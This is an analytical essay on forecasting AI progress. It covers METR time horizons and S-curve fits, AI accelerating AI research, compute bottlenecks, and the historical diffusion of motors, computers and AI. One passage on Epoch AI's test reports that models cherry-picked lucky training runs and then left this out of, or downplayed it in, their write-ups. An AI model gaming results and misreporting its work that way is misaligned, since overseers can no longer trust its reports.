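The data determine the growth rate k and the product c · e^(−k·t0), but not the ceiling c and the inflection point t0 separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later barely changes the early part of the curve. With a doubling time of seven months, a ceiling a thousand times higher needs an inflection point only about six years later.

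The two kinds of curve do separate eventually, but slowly:

| Position on the S-curve | Shortfall from a pure exponential |
|---|---|
| 5 doubling times before the inflection point | 3% |
| 3 before | 11% |
| 1 before | 33% |
| At the inflection point | 50% |
| 1 after | 67% |

A single horizon estimate can be off by a factor of two, as much as the shortfall at the inflection point. The errors partly cancel when comparing models, since a task that is oddly hard tends to be hard for all of them. Even so, nobody could have recognised an S-curve of this kind with confidence until it was well past its middle. METR says it does not fit one for the same reason, because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

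In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure the error in estimated ceilings. Their rule of thumb was that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one nine times out of ten. METR's points are far less accurate than that, and whether they covered half of the curve was what was in dispute.

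The choice of error measure made the S-curve look better than it was. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in minutes, so the newest models almost entirely determined the fit. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes and GPT-4o's was about 9, so a 10 percent miss adds 188 to the total squared error for GPT-5 and less than 1 for GPT-4o. The exponential's total over all 15 models was about 5,100, which a 71-minute miss on one model would be enough to produce. In effect, they fitted the S-curve to the last seven or eight models, which covered little more than a year, and a stretch that short is often close to a straight line.

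METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10 percent miss counts the same for every model, so scoring it in minutes put it at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues admitted that the comparison was not fair and that they had scored every curve on the data used to fit it. With 15 points, they had little data to hold back for a test. Opus 4.6 provided a test, and the S-curve missed its horizon by more than eight hours, compared with a typical miss of five minutes on the models used to fit the curve.

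### One S-curve after another

The best part of the paper is a theorem about technologies that multiply each other's effects. Suppose overall ability is the product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Each curve grows at a rate of about 1 before its inflection point and about 0 after it. The growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so the growth rate of the product f is roughly the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection points. With five curves, it falls from 5 to 0 in steps of about 1. On a chart with few and noisy points, f would be easy to mistake for a steady exponential during most of that decline.

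So an exponential trend can consist entirely of curves that level off, and past growth doesn't guarantee that another curve will arrive. Chips followed this pattern when clock speeds stopped rising and chip makers turned to many processors working at once. But the theorem fixes the number of curves in advance, and a forecaster doesn't know that number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a plateau built in unless a breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely one is.

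They were also probably wrong that base models had levelled off. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out intermediate steps, on 43 sets of questions. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a time horizon of only about three minutes, but the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. These questions differ from METR's software tasks, so the two horizons are not interchangeable. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is further evidence that base models had not levelled off.

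The plateau that Ge and colleagues saw in base models came, as they said, from the cost of scaling them. That constraint could be removed, but they fitted their S-curve as if it were permanent.

### Doubts about the exponential

There is still reason to doubt METR's trend line, partly because of its scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the scale more than improvements in the models. Later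 growth is harder to attribute to the scale.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or irreversible mistakes, and none scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered a model's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Messy tasks also tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, so messiness lowered success rates but did not slow their improvement.

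METR's time horizons also depend on whose time it counts. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon could thus correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks. It had about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates for the best models had come to depend on small choices in the analysis. In one check, METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. In May METR warned that it could not reliably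 measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a longer set of tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did much worse on the update's open-ended tasks, which need judgment. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, and those are also the easiest tasks to put in a test.

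The pace of growth is more certain than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR handles human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check covers only METR's own tasks.

### Horizons on real work

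In November 2026 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compared the trend with what OpenAI and Google report about models doing real work inside the two companies. It used the stricter horizon, at 80 percent success. Extrapolated METR horizons, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

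Part of this gap arises because the people who set tasks inside a company know its code, so their times resemble those of METR's maintainers more than those of its contractors. Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. This matters a great deal at the 80 percent level, because if a fifth of the jobs people hand to a model can't be done by anyone, a perfect worker would succeed on only 80 percent. Naam's other critics suggested that the index was a poor basis for the conversion and that Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use, might be far ahead.

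A fixed gap would not change the trend much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the latest pace real work would lag behind the tests by a year and a half. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the exponential on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how soon AI can take over long projects. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, an even shorter record than the one behind the S-curve.

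## Skilled researchers: how far AI can do their work

AI researchers work on long, open-ended projects, where test scores are the least reliable guide to what a model can do. If AI could take over those projects, the number of skilled researchers would stop limiting progress, and each model could help build the next one faster. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research, but much less evidence that it could do the research alone.

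### A workforce that grew and moved

NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, received 1,467 papers in 2012 and 21,575 in 2025, almost fifteen times as many. Many of the new researchers went to a few companies. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

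The United States has relied heavily on researchers from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, roughly the top fifth of the field, in its *Global AI Talent Tracker*.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
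| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

Many researchers trained in China used to leave, and more of them now stay. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. A shortage of researchers can therefore be fixed, but that takes years of training or a change in migration rules.

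High pay suggests that the best researchers are still scarce, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because large compute budgets make good researchers worth more even if compute is what limits the company. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute would gain $400 million a year from an idea that made its compute 1 percent more productive.

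### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) asked in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* what it took to keep progress steady. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year, doubling every two years, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a fall of nearly 7 percent a year. They also found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

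Rather than counting people, Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" in these figures by dividing firms' research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so the total includes money spent on equipment. The figures are therefore a good measure of how much harder progress became, but they can't show whether people or machines were the scarcer input.

The paper also estimates how quickly ideas get harder to find. For chips, research productivity fell in proportion to the number of transistors raised to the power of 0.2. Each doubling therefore made the next one about 15 percent harder, since 2^0.2 is 1.15. After 21 doublings, the next one is 2^4.2, or about 18, times as hard. If something similar holds for AI, the field needs a growing research effort just to keep its pace, and some of the help from AI will go towards supplying that extra effort.

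### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

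The assessors compared the growth of Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. How much the growth sped up depends on the analysis. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to allow for a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
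|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with the faster growth starting ten weeks after the jump | 1.69 times |

METR's overall judgment was "about twice" for tasks with a clear specification, and its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They thought AI probably caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Hiring may have contributed. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted by METR. Two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

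Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table describing which evidence it could not discuss.

One case partly shows how the public and private evidence differ. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

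The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

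### One speed-up or two

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did in 2024, and not from AI assistance. If AI assistance had doubled a pace that reinforcement learning had already doubled, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. They are not. OpenAI led the field after its speed-up, Anthropic leads it after its own, and each company has sped up only once.

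METR's own figures give this some support. The speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, as it should if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break, which counts against nostalgebraist's explanation unless Anthropic's early reinforcement learning was on too small a scale to have a visible effect.

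Reinforcement learning would raise Anthropic's growth rate once, whereas AI assistance should keep raising it as models improve. The year or so of scores since the break is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

### Giving AI the whole project

METR measured how fast people and AI work together. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do research without the people.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for graphics chips, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and, on a scale from 1 to 6, gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

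The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed their own broken computing environments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgment was weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both tested promising ideas on small, hand-made datasets, saw them fail and reported the failure as a finding. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

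Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways when it was given one of the questions. The more important reservation is that Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended in this way. Much of it is raising or lowering a known number, which agents do far better.

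Epoch AI's test in October came closer to that kind of work because it had a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

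Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own. So a person had to check every result, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Descriptions of the human method were probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither model matched it, so having the right idea was not enough. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several bad results, similar to what happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

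Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried AI on its own jobs, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for human work. One researcher's attempt in February had failed on every task. Hong then tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

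### What faster coding is worth

An AI that writes code but can't choose experiments still helps a researcher a good deal. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much, using Anthropic's published figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work got no faster, a standard formula gives their speed-up as the square root of 8, or 2.8. The answer barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code couldn't replace other work at all, and each experiment needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, even instant coding would only free the coding half of the day for thinking. Researchers would then complete twice as many experiments and write only twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code is therefore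 evidence that coding is not tied so rigidly to the rest of the job.

The eightfold figure is the weak point. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. His own central figure is 2.5.

Surveys of staff give higher numbers but deserve less weight. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain from one 2026 model, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought 1.6 times was closer. In the 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey and concluded that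 it offered little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small.

### Does compute become the limit?

People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think that automated researchers would remove the human speed limit. The research group Forethought argues that such an explosion would not need better chips, because AI systems could find software improvements that get more out of existing ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also expects fully autonomous development if the trend goes far enough, but adds the condition "given enough compute".

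Sceptics think computing hardware will determine how far AI can speed up research. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a team working faster with AI can write and debug its experiments in hours, but still has to wait for a cluster of chips to run them. The limit then moves from people to hardware and checking results.

Naam argues more broadly in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if each gain led to a further gain a fifth as large, the total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original gain, and the process would die out. METR's estimate, published six weeks later, looks larger than that, but it covers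 one company for one year. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

How far compute would hold back automated researchers depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is the elasticity of substitution again. Greenblatt's rough formula, quoted by Kwa, is

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

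With an elasticity of 1 and compute unchanged, labour must speed up about 3.5 times to double the pace of research. Todd's figures are less favourable. In his estimate, speeding up labour 1.6 times raises overall progress to only about 1.2 times its old pace, partly because some progress comes from compute alone.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimated the elasticity from data on four companies between 2014 and 2024 and got the two answers mentioned at the start, 2.58 and roughly zero. They differ because the second estimate assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models to be useful. The table keeps the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, holds compute fixed and varies only the elasticity.

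| Speed-up of labour | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 41 | 13 | 2.2 |
| without limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 2.2 |

At an elasticity of zero, every entry would be 1, because extra labour would be useless. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding if AI caused most of the speed-up. The other three columns have similar values at the speed-ups Kwa estimates, and they diverge only when labour becomes ten or a hundred times as productive. METR saw no bottleneck in October 2026, but this is therefore weak evidence that none is coming.

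Kwa notes, however, that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this multiplies the speed of research by about 1.6 each year, even if researchers gain nothing more from AI. A compute bottleneck would then slow the acceleration, not stop it, at least while companies can keep buying chips.

Running automated researchers also takes chips. According to dprkay, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of token use were using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Four more doublings would bring that to $120,000 a day, or about $30 million per researcher in a working year. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI only a tenth of the list price, each of those researchers would use $3 million a year of compute that could have gone to experiments.

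## Adoption: electric motors, computers and AI

The heaviest AI users at OpenAI go through thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a day, but most managers elsewhere use very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

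Slow adoption limits a technology's effect on the economy, but it is weak evidence about what the technology can do. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries "diffusion", and the time between its invention and its use in a given place the "adoption lag". The example of slow adoption they cite most often is the electric motor.

### One motor for one steam engine

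In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published "The Dynamo and the Computer" for economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. David pointed out that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, had looked just as disappointing around 1900, and that factories took about forty years to get much out of them.

In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were working, a breakdown could stop a whole room, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

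Factories probably first used an electric motor in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw its power from a dam some distance away, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

The next arrangement was group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of related machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that group drive remained in fashion until the 1920s, and that owners often just added motors to their existing equipment. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be built on a single storey with light walls,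 and machines could be placed in the order of the work. Materials moved through the factory faster, and one department could stop for changes while the others kept running.

The table combines David's figure for 1899 with shares from David and Wright and productivity figures from Devine, rescaled so that 1899 is 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
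|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose 28 percent in the twenty years it took electric motors to supply half of factory power, and 72 percent in the next ten years.

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David, who blamed the delay on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an old mill spends $90 on wages and coal to make a bale of cloth. A new electric mill would have running costs of $75 a bale, but paying for the building and motors would add $20, for a total of $95. The owner keeps the old mill, although nobody would build another like it. Replacing it becomes worthwhile only when cheaper power or better methods bring the new mill's running costs below $70.

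Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from factories' own generators. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than ten years before. David and Wright attribute the surge to both electrification and the changed labour market, and David had estimated in 1990 that motors accounted for about half of it. Cheaper power or scarcer labour might have shortened the forty-year delay, so other important technologies don't necessarily have to take as long.

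### Computers and the productivity statistics

David was addressing a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow raised in a 1987 book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972 and by 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives a rate of only 0.8 percent for 1988 to 1996.

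Part of the answer was that there were not yet many computers. A type of capital adds to growth roughly its share of national income times its own growth rate. By Daniel Sichel's estimates for 1987 to 1993, which David cites, hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income and grew 17 percent a year, and software earned 0.7 percent and grew 15 percent. Together they added

0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year,

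which is easy to miss in noisy statistics. David accepted the arithmetic but thought it left the collapse in productivity growth unexplained. He expected a recovery once firms had changed their methods, skills and organisation, and he warned that this usually takes decades.

Productivity growth was already recovering. From 1995 to 2004 American output per hour grew by just under 3 percent a year, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s. Retail was among the industries that gained most, after Walmart and its rivals reorganised their supply chains around bar codes and shared sales data.

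The faster growth lasted only about a decade. From late 2007 to late 2019, output per hour grew 1.5 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Computers kept improving throughout those years, so better machines alone were not enough to sustain the faster growth.

### Investment that nobody counts

Statistics can also hide the early benefits of a technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) notes that firms have to invest in new processes, training and data before they benefit from a technology like AI. National accounts record a new computer as investment, but they leave out most of the staff time spent reorganising work around it.

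Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work. In the third year, they return to production, and the new methods raise everyone's output by a tenth.

| Year | Goods made | Value of the redesign work | Official growth | Growth including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | −10% | 0% |
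| 3 | 110 | 0 | +22% | +10% |

Productivity seems to fall and then leap, which gives the curve its J shape. In the second year, the accounts omit an investment the firm produced, so they understate its output. In the third, some of the apparent gain in efficiency is a return on that investment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to American data on computers. When they counted the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official measure. They inferred the hidden investment largely from how far firms' market values exceeded the recorded value of their assets. A weakness of this method is that share prices also reflect market power and optimism.

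The J-curve is hard to test early on, because productivity also falls at a firm that spends heavily on a useless technology. Only a later upturn distinguishes the two cases.

### Adoption lags across countries

The motor and the computer are two cases from one country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

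Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* infers the date from how use of the technology grew. In its model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then settles into steadier growth, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started late. The estimated lag between a technology's invention and its adoption averages 47 years, with a median of 35. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two-thirds of the country and technology pairs with enough data.

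Adoption lags have shortened. In the draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before the internet. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

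| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The last rows exaggerate the trend. The 4G data end in 2023, too early to show a 40-year lag for a technology from 2009. They also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, including people who don't use it. Solar power is an exception to the trend, since it was available for decades but stayed too expensive for most uses.

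A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used there. Fink and colleagues estimate that once developing countries have adopted a technology, they use it about 53 percent as intensively as rich ones. A chatbot reaches any country with internet access within days of its release, unless a government or the company blocks it. With AI, the long delay is therefore likely to come after arrival, while people and firms work out what to do with it.

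### How far AI has spread

Americans adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. In surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, not quite three years after ChatGPT came out. At a similar point, the personal computer had reached about 20 percent and the internet about 30 percent.

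For firms, the answer depends on whom the survey asks and what counts as use.

| Measure of AI use by firms | Share |
|---|---|
| All US firms with employees, used AI in the past two weeks (early October 2026) | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, same survey (autumn 2026) | 40.7% |
| US firms paying for an AI product (September 2026) | over 50% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives (early 2026) | 69% |

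The first two figures come from a US Census Bureau survey, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The survey includes many very small firms, which lower the average. The third figure, from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), uses data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are not representative of American businesses.

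The Census series also produced a false plateau. In September 2025 Apollo, an investment firm, published a chart titled to say that AI adoption was trending down among large companies. When Willison redrew it a year later, use had risen steadily through 2026 in firms of every size. Levels before and after November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau then broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), this change alone raised measured use from about 10 to about 18 percent. But the rise since then was measured with the same question throughout.

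These figures allow a rough comparison with the electric motor. If use p follows an S-curve towards 100 percent, ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by the same amount every year, so two readings are enough to calculate the speed of adoption.

| | Earlier reading | Later reading | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors, share of factory power | 5% (1899) | 50% (1919) | 0.15 |
| AI, share of US working hours | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) | 0.46 |
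| AI, share of US firms | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 0.50 |

The figures for hours come from Bick and colleagues. They are the closest match to the figures for motors because both measure how much of the work a technology does, not just how many firms have tried it. AI is spreading about three times as fast as the motor did. At a rate of 0.46 a year, going from 5 to 50 percent takes a little over six years, compared with twenty for the motor. Nobody knows whether the ceiling is 100 percent, and two readings less than a year apart are weak evidence for a forecast. The comparison does suggest that AI adoption in 2025 was at about the same level as motor adoption in 1899.

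### Effects on output, pay and jobs

AI can save a lot of time in controlled settings. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent, with much larger gains for beginners. The savings are small across the whole workforce. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI saved about 1.6 percent of all American working hours in 2025.

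If people had used all of that time for equally productive work, output per hour would have grown roughly 0.6 percentage points a year faster since ChatGPT appeared, but they probably did not. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found that chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, with no measurable effect on their earnings or hours. The study was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 2 percent.

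Firms give a similar account. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it.

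Averages can hide losses for particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same jobs had no such decline. This could happen with few firms reporting job cuts, because hiring fewer beginners in a handful of occupations barely changes a firm's total employment.

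National productivity statistics have become more encouraging, but they do not establish that AI is raising productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on December 8, 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But that period began three years before ChatGPT, and manufacturing productivity has barely grown. Quarterly figures are also unreliable. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) notes that the bureau revised the third quarter's annualised growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, and reports that economists expect large gains from AI in the future.

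Workers received little of the latest gain. Real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent over the same year. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, though many things besides AI affect that share.

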